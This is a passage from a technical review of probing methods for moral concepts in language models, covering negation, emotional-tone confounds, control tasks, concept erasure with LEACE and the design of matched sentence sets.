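| Proposal | 8 open-source models, first audit | 8 US commercial models, first audit | 7 Chinese commercial models, first audit | 4 small open-weight models, second audit |
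|---|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store. | 29% | 25% | 31% | 24% |
| He should not rob the store. | 80% | 40% | 27% | 77% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. | 46% | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. | 97% | 61% | 49% | 100% |

The 80% is the share of cases in which the open-source models disagreed with the prohibition, not the share in which they recommended the act. In the second audit, the small open-weight models agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, so adding "not" barely changed how often they agreed. Elkins and Chun call this negation-blindness, but a general preference for answering "disagree" would produce the same averages.

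The 97% figure is even harder to interpret because the last proposal changes more than polarity. A model's disagreement with it may reflect only a preference for saving the daughter.

Two annotators checked the counting rule by labelling 198 responses according to what the model's decision and reasoning together expressed. Of the 102 responses that the rule counted as endorsement, 39 did not genuinely endorse the act, and 25 of those opposed it. Under the last framing, the error rate was 46%. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, genuine support across all 16 models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the last framing. Simple negation slightly lowered genuine support overall, although the small models' agree/disagree answers suggest a huge increase. The rule was least reliable for these models, whose reasoning contradicted their decision in 32% of the labelled responses.

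The second audit doesn't independently confirm the first, because both use the same dilemmas and many of the same models. The commercial models are from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 generation, which has since been succeeded by newer models. In one comparison, reasoning also reduced the swing between framings. Grok 4.1's largest swing averaged 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it.

### From answers to hidden states

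These audits measure answers, and a model can answer wrongly even when its hidden states reflect the negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a …" and the same prompt with "not". The models preferred the correct one of two answers for 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding "not" shifted the preference towards the newly correct answer, though often not by enough to change the outcome.

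Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the named concept whether or not the prompt negates it. Blocking attention to earlier words, starting at a well-chosen layer, raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%. In the two models they examined most closely, the middle layers already represented the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promoted words like "solid". *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) provides related evidence from a task in which models judge one sentence in light of another. Altering the event and polarity components together controlled the answer more reliably than altering either alone.

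If models process moral prompts in the same way, a probe on a middle layer could classify "did not rob" correctly even if the model answers questions about it badly. The audits are a good reason to test moral probes on negated sentences, but they don't predict how well the probes will do. As with vocabulary, stable answers from the model don't show that a probe is reliable.

### What happened to truth probes

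Researchers have studied negation much more thoroughly in probes that separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on hidden states from Meta's LLaMA 30B, using almost entirely affirmative statements. Depending on the layer, accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts but 37–41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, since negation reverses the label, and guessing would have scored 50%. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

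Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose relation to truth depends on polarity. In simplified form,

h = t·g + t·p·q + noise

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction and q the polarity-dependent one. In affirmative statements, truth shifts the hidden state along g + q, so this is the direction a difference in means finds. In negated statements, truth shifts it along g − q. The probe's score for a negated statement is therefore, apart from the noise,

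t·(g + q)·(g − q) = t·(|g|² − |q|²)

If g is longer than q, the probe ranks true negated statements above false ones. If q is longer, it ranks them in reverse.

Fitting both directions on affirmative and negated statements together largely solved the problem. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal* by its first author, the resulting classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It also detected 95% of lies in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

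The balance between the general truth direction and the polarity-dependent one changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUC was close to 0, which means the probes almost completely reversed true and false. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share, and the probes worked on negated statements as well.

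Results also vary by model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran the same kind of test on six topics, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six, those on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. The 8B model's mixed result may be partly due to the choice of layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced at that layer in the model's instruction-tuned version.

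The same calculation would work for moral probes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) obtains the two truth directions from the average hidden states of four groups of statements: affirmative and negated, true and false. With averages for the four kinds of sentence about helping and robbing, the corresponding directions are

valence direction = (robbed + did not help) − (helped + did not rob)

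verb direction = (robbed + did not rob) − (helped + did not help)

A moral probe fitted only to affirmative sentences would contain both directions in equal proportion. The formula for truth implies that it would classify negated sentences backwards in any layer where the verb direction is the longer of the two. The results for truth suggest looking for this reversal first in early layers and weaker models.

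Negated sentences are harder to label for morality than for truth. Negating a true statement makes it false, but not helping someone is wrong only if they needed help and the person could have given it, and not robbing a cyclist deserves little credit. Even an accurate moral probe should therefore score many negated sentences closer to neutral than the originals.

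## Control tasks and removal of a confounding direction

Four sentences are enough to test a probe for negation, because a writer can simply add or delete "not". Tone is harder to isolate, since it depends on the whole sentence and tends to change with the conduct described. With an existing dataset, researchers can instead control for a confound statistically. The best-known control is to refit the probe on random labels, but this does not detect tone. Researchers can also measure how much the hidden states add to a known tone score, or erase tone from the hidden states and refit the probe.

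### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. Their probes identified parts of speech in the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar or meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

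selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network also learned most of the random tags. It could have learned the real ones in the same way, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

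A control task for moral probes would randomly label each verb in the dataset "permissible" or "wrong" and apply that label to every sentence containing the verb. "Betrayed" might be labeled permissible and "greeted" wrong. The researcher would then refit the same probe on the same layer, and repeat this with new random labels because a single set could match the real labels by chance. The test sentences have to reuse verbs from the training sentences. If 70% of them do, the highest possible control accuracy is 70% plus half of the remaining 30%, or 85%. If none do, every probe scores about 50% and the control task is useless.

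This control only partly addresses vocabulary. High control accuracy shows that a probe could have memorised which verbs are bad, not that it did. The coin-toss labels also ignore context, so "killed" has the same label in "killed the witness" and "killed an hour". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this criticism of control tasks, arguing that the ideal solution to one is "a pure memorizer", which is a poor model of any real language task.

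### Sixty-four sentences in 2,048 dimensions

Memorisation was easy for the six moral-foundation probes for OLMo-2 1B, which had only 64 training sentences each. To fit the training labels exactly, a probe has to satisfy one equation per sentence:

w·hᵢ + c = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 64

where yᵢ is +1 or −1. That is 64 equations in 2,049 unknowns (2,048 weights and a constant). They have a solution for every possible set of labels, unless one hidden state is a weighted sum of others (for example because a sentence occurs twice). There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, ways to label 64 sentences, and a linear probe can fit practically all of them. Perfect accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence of anything.

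Held-out accuracy is better evidence. On the untrained version of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the same six probes averaged 51% on held-out sentences, which is about chance. The average rose to 73% after the language model had trained for 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. The number of sentences and dimensions stayed the same, so the probes' capacity to memorise can't explain the rise. The language model must have learned something that separates the moral sentences from the neutral ones, but it could be how emotionally charged the sentences are.

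Reblitz-Richardson also refitted each probe on 200 random resamples of its 32 training pairs. From layer 6 upwards, the new directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original one in nearly every case. This is some evidence that the directions don't depend on a few unusual sentences, although a typical resample contains about 63% of the original pairs, which by itself keeps the similarity high. A consistent difference in tone would also make a direction just as stable as a consistent difference in morality.

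### Why a tone probe passes the control task

In the first worked example, tone agreed with the moral label in 90% of texts. A probe that detects only tone therefore scores 90% on the moral labels. It scores about 50% on the coin-toss labels, because those labels are unrelated to tone. Its selectivity is 40 points out of a possible 50, even though it does not detect wrongness.

A control task breaks every link between the labels and the meaning of the text, including the link to the confound. It can therefore distinguish a probe that memorises words from one that uses some general property of the text, but it cannot show which general property the probe uses. For a moral probe, high selectivity shows only that the hidden states encode something that predicts the moral labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate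 that the hidden states genuinely encode the property in question, which is too strong a conclusion for a moral probe.

Trying to raise selectivity can make the tone problem worse. Hewitt and Liang found that a well-chosen penalty on large weights made probes more selective. But a strong penalty also moves a probe towards the difference in means, and so makes it rely more on tone.

Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by this measure. Other tests in the paper contradicted this result. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn the random labels, with no contribution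 from the model's representations.

A probe that relies on cues other than tone can also pass a control task. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the five parts of ETHICS in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used no control tasks. Their main evidence against surface cues was that the probes transferred unevenly. A probe trained on the deontology part scored 67% on virtue, while one trained on commonsense scored 51% on justice. They argued that a probe relying on generic cues would transfer evenly. But each part of ETHICS has its own templates, and tone may predict the label in one part and not in another, so a probe relying on surface cues could also transfer unevenly.

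After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios and found that the probes' predictions before and after rewording correlated only weakly. They also added the probe directions to the models' hidden states. This changed whether a model preferred answer A or B but did not make the ethical answers more accurate. They concluded that the probes partly rely on the wording of the benchmark's templates. A control task would probably have missed this, because template wording, like tone, is unrelated to random word labels.

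### Shuffling labels among texts with the same tone

Shuffling labels only among examples with the same tone does show whether a probe detects more than tone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method to control for position instead. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would help the model when copied into an attempt to answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and refitted the probes. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

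For a moral probe, the researcher would sort the texts by tone and shuffle the moral labels within each group. In the 90% example, nine tenths of the unpleasant texts would still have the label "wrong", but the labels would no longer depend on what anyone did in the texts. A tone probe scores 90% before and after shuffling, so its selectivity with this control is zero. A perfect moral probe scores 100% on the real labels, and no probe can exceed 90% on new texts with shuffled labels, so its selectivity is 10 points.

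Any probe could gain at most ten points here, because tone and label disagree in only 10% of the texts. The tone groups must also be narrow, because if the only groups are "pleasant" and "unpleasant", a probe can still gain by telling a horrifying text from a mildly unpleasant one.

### What hidden states add to tone and words

Comparing a probe with the lexical floor means subtracting one accuracy from another. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out a weakness in this kind of comparison. Suppose that a layer represents only the parts of speech that the word alone doesn't determine. Such cases are rare, so a probe on that layer would score below a word baseline, and the difference would be negative even though the layer contains something the baseline lacks. They propose giving the baseline information to both probes:

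gain = performance(B and h) − performance(B)

where B is the baseline information and h the hidden state. For a moral probe, B could contain a tone score, a toxicity score, the number of negations and the word counts. A hidden state that merely repeats this information adds nothing.

Performance can be accuracy, but Hewitt and colleagues measure it in bits:

gain = H(label | B) − H(label | B, h)

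Here H is the lowest average value of −log₂ p that a probe of the chosen type can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. In the 90% example, with balanced labels, H is 1 bit when the probe is given no information and 0.47 bits when it is given the tone. A hidden state that contains only tone has a gain of zero, and one from which a probe can read wrongness perfectly has a gain of 0.47 bits.

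In ELMo's second layer, conditioning on word identity raised the estimate for parts of speech from 0.16 to 0.20 bits but left the estimate for sentiment at 0.13. The choice between subtracting and conditioning therefore affects the estimate for some properties but not others.

Conditional probing depends on how accurately B measures tone. Suppose that tone matches the moral label in 90% of texts, and that a sentiment dictionary identifies tone correctly in 85%, with errors unrelated to the moral label. The dictionary's score then matches the moral label in 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of texts. Adding a hidden state that contains the exact tone and nothing about morality raises accuracy to 90%. The 12-point gain comes entirely from measuring tone more accurately.

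*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research post on Google's Gemma-3-27B, shows how much a stronger baseline can change a result. The post describes a probe that predicts which tasks the model prefers. On topics left out of training, its predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.82. A probe on the version without instruction tuning reached 0.63, and a baseline using text embeddings from a separate small model reached 0.35. A reader objected that this embedding model had only 22 million parameters. When the author switched to embeddings from a much larger Qwen3 model, the baseline came close to 0.63. Most of the apparent advantage of the untuned model's hidden states had come from the weak baseline, although the instruction-tuned model kept a clear lead.

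Conditional probing also needs a lot of data, because it assumes that both probes perform nearly as well as the best possible probe of their type. Neither probe would do so with 64 sentences, thousands of word counts and 2,048 further dimensions.

### Counting the bits needed to transmit the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of a message. Two people both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both train the same probe on everything sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block takes. If the first block has t₁ labels and there are K classes, the total length is

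L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

A second version of the method counts the cost of the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β‖α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The distribution α describes the probe's weights before training, and β describes them afterwards. KL(β‖α) measures how far β is from α, and it is larger for a probe that needs very precise weights.

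Voita and Titov tested both versions on Hewitt and Liang's task, using a neural network probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. The probe could learn both, but memorising the random tags took far more data. The block-by-block method took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, and the version that counts the weights explicitly took 85 and 470.

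Like selectivity, description length can expose memorisation, but a confound that is easy to learn also shortens the description. In the 90% example, 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits without a probe and about 470 bits if the receiver can detect tone. A probe that learns tone from the first few texts gives a short message, and a purely moral probe could need a longer one if wrongness takes longer to learn. This can be corrected by giving the sender and the receiver the tone score at the start and counting how many more bits the hidden states save. Hewitt and colleagues note that their method can be combined with description length in this way.

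The block sizes also need adjusting for moral datasets. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which would be less than one sentence in a set of 240 sentence pairs.

### Erasing a direction

Erasure changes the hidden states themselves. The simplest method takes a tone direction u of length 1 and subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The researcher then refits the moral probe on h′. If it still works, it must be using something other than that direction.

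One direction rarely contains everything that a classifier can learn about a property. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a tone classifier, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until a new classifier can predict tone no better than chance. This can remove many dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) used 20 rounds to erase parts of speech from BERT, which removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

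They proved that a much smaller change is enough. A linear classifier trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. This is because a linear score averaged over a class equals the score of the class mean. If the means are equal, so are the average scores, and for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, varying the scores around that average can't lower the average loss.

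Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. For a property with two values, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the mean hidden states of unpleasant and pleasant texts, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The fraction estimates how unpleasant the text is, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. For two-valued tone this removes one dimension, and for BERT's 18 parts of speech it removed 17. The same approach can erase toxicity or negation, given labels for them. The eraser needs more texts than dimensions, however. With 64 texts in 2,048 dimensions, the fraction would fit any tone labels exactly, even random ones.

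### A moral probe before and after erasure

This example uses invented numbers in the earlier model, h = y·a + s·b + noise. The vectors a and b are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. Tone and label have a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

To erase tone, the researcher first needs a tone direction. A difference in means computed on these texts gives b + 0.8a, which contains wrongness for the same reason that the moral direction contained tone. Removing it leaves a single useful score:

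y − 0.8s + noise

On average, this is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a wrong act described unpleasantly and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for one described pleasantly.

| Probe | Tone agrees with label (90% of texts) | Tone disagrees (10%) | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, before erasure | 100% | 1% | 90% |
| Refitted after erasing a tone direction from the same texts | 64% | 100% | 68% |
| Refitted after erasing a tone direction from non-moral texts | 98% | 98% | 98% |

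The hidden states contain enough information about morality for 98% accuracy, as the last row shows, so the fall from 90% to 68% in the second row is not evidence that they contain little. Erasure removed most of the moral signal from the typical texts because the tone direction came from data in which unpleasant texts were mostly about wrong acts. In texts without moral content, such as hotel reviews, the difference in means is b, and erasing it leaves the moral signal intact.

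LEACE has the same problem. It makes the mean hidden states of pleasant and unpleasant texts equal, so if those texts differ in morality on average, it also removes that difference.

Erasure also doesn't make a refitted probe equally accurate for both tones. The probe in the second row detects 64% of unpleasantly described wrongs and nearly all pleasantly described ones. Belrose and colleagues found a similar effect after erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They measured how much the share of correctly identified professions differed between men and women. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier raised it to 0.158.

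### When erasure removes the wrong feature

Kumar and colleagues had already criticised iterative projection because the classifier that locates the unwanted property may itself rely on correlated features. They proved that the first projection can then mix the unwanted features with the useful ones, and that enough further projections can destroy all the information in the representation. In their experiments, the method removed more of the useful features as the correlation grew, until the main classifier performed at chance.

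The invented example shows the mixing. Take a clean moral probe that reads only a and ignores tone, so that its score is y plus noise. After an ordinary projection that removes the direction b + 0.8a, the same probe's score is

0.86y − 0.69s + noise

The probe now depends on tone, though it didn't before, and it gives pleasant texts higher scores for wrongness. If its accuracy drops, a researcher may conclude that it relied on tone before the removal. Kumar and colleagues warn against this inference, which is common in studies that remove a property and measure how much accuracy falls.

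The size of the drop also depends on the removal method. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B and measured how well it then predicted text. Its average prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that does more damage to other information. Removing random directions had no visible effect. If they had used only the older method, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

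Erasing a tone direction b can also remove moral signal if b is not at right angles to the moral direction a, even when b comes from non-moral texts. Only the part of a that is perpendicular to b remains. With a cosine of 0.6 between them, 80% of the length of a remains, and accuracy in the invented example falls from 98% to 95%. With a cosine of 0.9, only 44% remains and accuracy falls to 81%. A drop in accuracy is therefore ambiguous, because we can't tell from the data whether the shared part is tone or a moral feature that happens to point the same way. The test is still informative when a probe stays accurate after erasure.

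### Tone that erasure leaves behind

LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can learn. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 or −1 for pleasant texts and +3 or −3 for unpleasant ones, with each sign equally common. The number averages zero for both kinds of text, so LEACE doesn't change it, yet its square identifies the tone every time. A linear moral probe on the same layer can't compute the square, but a neural network probe can, and so can the language model's later layers, which may turn tone back into a form that a linear probe can read. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues also describe a procedure that erases a property from each layer in order, starting with the first. They suspect that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

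Erasure can also leave differences in degree of tone. If texts are labelled only "pleasant" or "unpleasant", the eraser equalises the averages of the two groups, but a horrifying text may still differ from a mildly unpleasant one. Graded tone scores would help, although the guarantee would then cover only least-squares regression.

It is also unclear what an erased hidden state represents. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, used LEACE only for medical symptoms, which a patient either has or lacks. It treats erasure as ill-defined for properties like gender or occupation, where a change replaces one value with another and neither means "absent". The same is true of pleasant and unpleasant. This problem matters more when the erased state is returned to the model and the model's answer is interpreted as a response to a neutral text. It matters less for refitting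 a probe, which only requires removing the information.

Removing a direction once may not reliably change a model's behaviour. *Value Entanglement* (2026) had to subtract a moral direction with double weight, which reverses it, to test its effect on ratings such as those for grammar.

No one seems to have published a study that erases emotional tone and then refits a moral probe. The closest work is *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used LEACE to erase sentiment from BERT but did not fit a moral probe. Erasure reduced the distance between the two sentences of a minimal pair by 3% in layer 3 and 7% in layer 9. As a control, removing random directions, scaled to cause a disturbance of the same size, changed the distances by less than 1%.

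The same design would work for OLMo's compositional moral pairs. The tone direction should come from reviews or other texts without moral content, because the tone of moral texts is correlated with wrongness. Several thousand texts would be needed, because the model has 2,048 dimensions. After erasing the tone direction, the researcher would refit the moral probe and repeat the transfer test between kinds of pair, then do the same with a random direction erased for comparison. If transfer accuracy stayed near 0.85 without the tone direction, linearly readable tone could not explain the transfer.

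## Sentence pairs that separate wrong from unpleasant

Erasure and conditional probing try to correct for tone after the dataset is built. Researchers can instead write new sentences in which wrongness and unpleasantness vary independently. They need examples of all four combinations: wrong and unpleasant, wrong and pleasant, permissible and unpleasant, and permissible and pleasant.

### Four sentences about a diary

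In this set, the third word decides whether the nurse does anything wrong, and the fifth word sets the tone.

| Sentence | Correct label | Tone probe | Wrongness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse read the crying patient's diary. | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| The nurse read the smiling patient's diary. | wrong | permissible (error) | wrong |
| The nurse ignored the crying patient's diary. | permissible | wrong (error) | permissible |
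| The nurse ignored the smiling patient's diary. | permissible | permissible | permissible |

With many such sets, a probe that detects only tone scores 100% in the first and last cells and 0% in the other two, or 50% overall, while a probe that detects only wrongness scores 100% in all four.

Most real probes probably fall somewhere in between, and accuracy can hide how much they rely on tone. The average probe scores in the four cells are more informative:

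wrongness effect = (read, crying + read, smiling − ignored, crying − ignored, smiling) / 4

tone effect = (read, crying + ignored, crying − read, smiling − ignored, smiling) / 4

The 90% probe in the first worked example had the score y + 3.2s, so its wrongness effect is 1 and its tone effect is 3.2. The version with equally long vectors had the score y + 0.8s, so it would classify all four sentences correctly even though tone affects its score almost as much as wrongness does.

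A similar comparison uses pairs in which tone favours the incorrect answer. If the nurse who reads the diary has a smiling patient and the nurse who ignores it has a crying one, a probe gets the pair right only if wrongness changes its score more than tone does.

### Rules for writing the set

All sentences about one scenario should have the same number of words and tokens, because otherwise a probe can use length as a cue. Models split words into tokens differently, so researchers have to count tokens separately for each model.

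The edited word should also be in the same place. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden states before the edit are identical in both sentences. In a ten-token sentence, an edit at the third token can change eight hidden states, but an edit at the ninth can change only two. If the wrongness edits always came first, as they do in the diary set, a probe that averages over tokens could seem more sensitive to wrongness than it is. Half of the scenarios should therefore have the tone word first.

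The tone word should not describe the wrongdoer's attitude. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to everyday dilemmas, for example by putting "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" before a sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder. Pleasant emotions mostly raised the models' ratings of how acceptable the act was, and unpleasant ones mostly lowered them. But remorse raised the ratings and relief lowered them, perhaps because both suggest something about the narrator's character. In the diary set, the tone comes from the patient. Readers might judge the nurse differently if she were the one smiling or crying.

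People should rate every sentence for both wrongness and tone, since a writer who tries to vary the two independently may not succeed. For example, readers may judge it more wrong to read a crying patient's diary than a smiling patient's. *Value Entanglement* provides a model for this check, although it varied grammar instead of tone. It took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each with four levels of grammatical error. One group of 67 people rated the sentences for morality and another group of 67 rated them for grammar, so nobody's answer to one question could influence their answer to the other. The two sets of average ratings correlated at only 0.05.

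Language models are a poor substitute for human raters of tone, because they can confuse tone with wrongness. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, the added emotions moved Qwen-3-8B's ratings by +1.21 and −1.15 points on average on a seven-point scale, while human ratings showed no systematic shift. In *Value Entanglement*, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of grammatically correct sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to one about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to fund clean water. Wrongness could affect such a model's ratings of tone as well.

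Sentences that differ by only a few words can still differ in tone in a way that matches their labels. The justice part of ETHICS contains groups of four nearly identical sentences. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. The reasonable versions give an anniversary or a birthday as the reason, and the unreasonable ones give his brother's death or her own infidelity. Both reasonable versions mention something pleasant and both unreasonable ones mention something unpleasant, so a probe that detected only tone would get all four right.

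Finally, all versions of a scenario have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. If a probe has memorised "nurse" and "diary" from a training sentence labelled wrong, it will tend to misclassify the matching permissible sentence in the test set, which makes its accuracy misleadingly low. Paraphrases that are split between the two sets inflate accuracy instead. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, expanded a few contrasts into 284 pairs by changing "morally" to "ethically" or adding openings like "In general". They used the pairs to alter a model's verdicts, which requires no such split. But if someone trained a probe on pairs that came in groups of four variants, and put a random fifth of the pairs in the test set, about 99% of the test pairs would have another variant in the training set (1 − 0.2³).

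### Why a one-word swap leaves a word cue

When two sentences with opposite labels differ in one word, only that word accounts for the difference in label. The cue is obvious in Liga and Yu's pair "Helping others" and "Harming others". It is subtler in "Lying to save lives" and "Lying to save face", but a classifier can still learn to associate "lives" with permissible acts and "face" with wrong ones. The diary set has the same problem, because every sentence with "read" is labelled "wrong".

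Using different words in the training and test sets prevents a bag-of-words classifier from exploiting this cue, but not a classifier that knows which words have similar meanings. A stronger solution is to use every word equally often with both labels. The diary set needs only one more noun to do this:

| | diary | chart |
|---|---|---|
| **read** | wrong | permissible |
| **ignored** | permissible | wrong |

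A nurse should read a patient's medical chart and leave the diary alone. Combining the two verbs, the two nouns and a smiling or crying patient gives eight sentences in which no single word predicts the label. For the same reason as with "not" and "rob", a classifier that adds up word weights and a linear probe on averages of fixed word vectors each get at most three of the four verb-noun combinations right. A probe on hidden states can do better if the language model has combined the verb with the noun. In these sentences, the hidden states can't reflect that combination until the last word, so the probe should use the end of the sentence rather than an average over all tokens.

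### Framing crossed with verdict

Shi's study of rule-based and consequence-based questions is the closest published design for moral text. It has 1,452 examples, with 180 in the training set for each combination of framing and verdict. In all three models tested, the verdict direction correlated at least 0.85 with the verdict and less than 0.06 with the framing. The framing direction showed the opposite pattern. Ideally, a tone direction and a wrongness direction would separate in the same way.

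But Shi did not balance tone. In one permissible example, Caden hugs a friend who is having a panic attack, and in one prohibited example, an accountant steals from his company. The verdict direction could therefore still contain tone. The balance also holds only across the whole dataset, not within each source, so a probe can partly predict the framing from the source. When Shi left out one source at a time, the framing probe scored 90% to 100% on three sources but 52% on the fourth, where both kinds of question have nearly the same opening.

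The test set also includes ten conflict pairs, in which the two framings lead to opposite verdicts on the same act. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug. A 70-year-old was first on the waiting list, but a ten-year-old would gain about 60 more years of life. Giving the dose to the 70-year-old is acceptable under first come, first served, but unacceptable if the question is about years of life saved. A classifier that ignores the framing gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets exactly one right.

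Qwen2.5-7B answered four of the ten rule-framed conflict questions correctly and eight of the ten consequence-framed ones. After Shi added the framing direction to its hidden states, it answered seven of the rule-framed questions correctly and still eight of the consequence-framed ones. Ten questions are too few to establish much, since someone guessing at random would get seven or more right 17% of the time. An equivalent conflict pair for tone would be a nurse who reads a smiling patient's diary and a nurse who ignores a crying patient's diary.

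### Matched controls for a pain direction

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes pain from other bad states in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used a wider range of controls than any of the moral studies did. The study provides no evidence about how models represent morality, but a moral study could copy much of its design.

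The main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe kinds of pain, including grief and humiliation. The other five, which each share one property with pain, cover fear, negative emotions such as anger, bad events, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral statements. The team wrote one version in natural language and another from a fixed template with matched verbs and lengths. On held-out sentences, the pain direction reached an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 for the natural version and 0.85 to 0.94 for the template version.

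One control set tested whether the pain direction also detects injury, using sentences about injuries that cause no pain because the body part is numb. In every model, these sentences scored lower than the pain sentences but higher than the other controls, so the direction does detect injury to some extent. A moral study could use sentences that look like descriptions of wrongdoing but aren't, such as "The actor stabbed the king in the final scene". Another test changed the target of an insult, from "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The insult still scored higher on the pain direction than neutral conversations did, but the gap shrank by about half. Word cues can't easily explain this drop, since the wording was almost the same.

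The choice of controls also affects how similar two directions appear. The pain direction had a cosine of only 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion, which seems to show that they are nearly unrelated. But Tagliabue and colleagues had computed the pain direction by subtracting the average of all five controls. Three of those are unpleasant, so if all unpleasant categories share a component n, the subtraction leaves

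n − (3/5)n = 0.4n

When the team used neutral sentences as the baseline for both directions, the cosine rose to 0.77. A moral direction computed by subtracting unpleasant but permissible acts would look similarly independent of tone. Measuring accuracy in the four cells avoids this problem.

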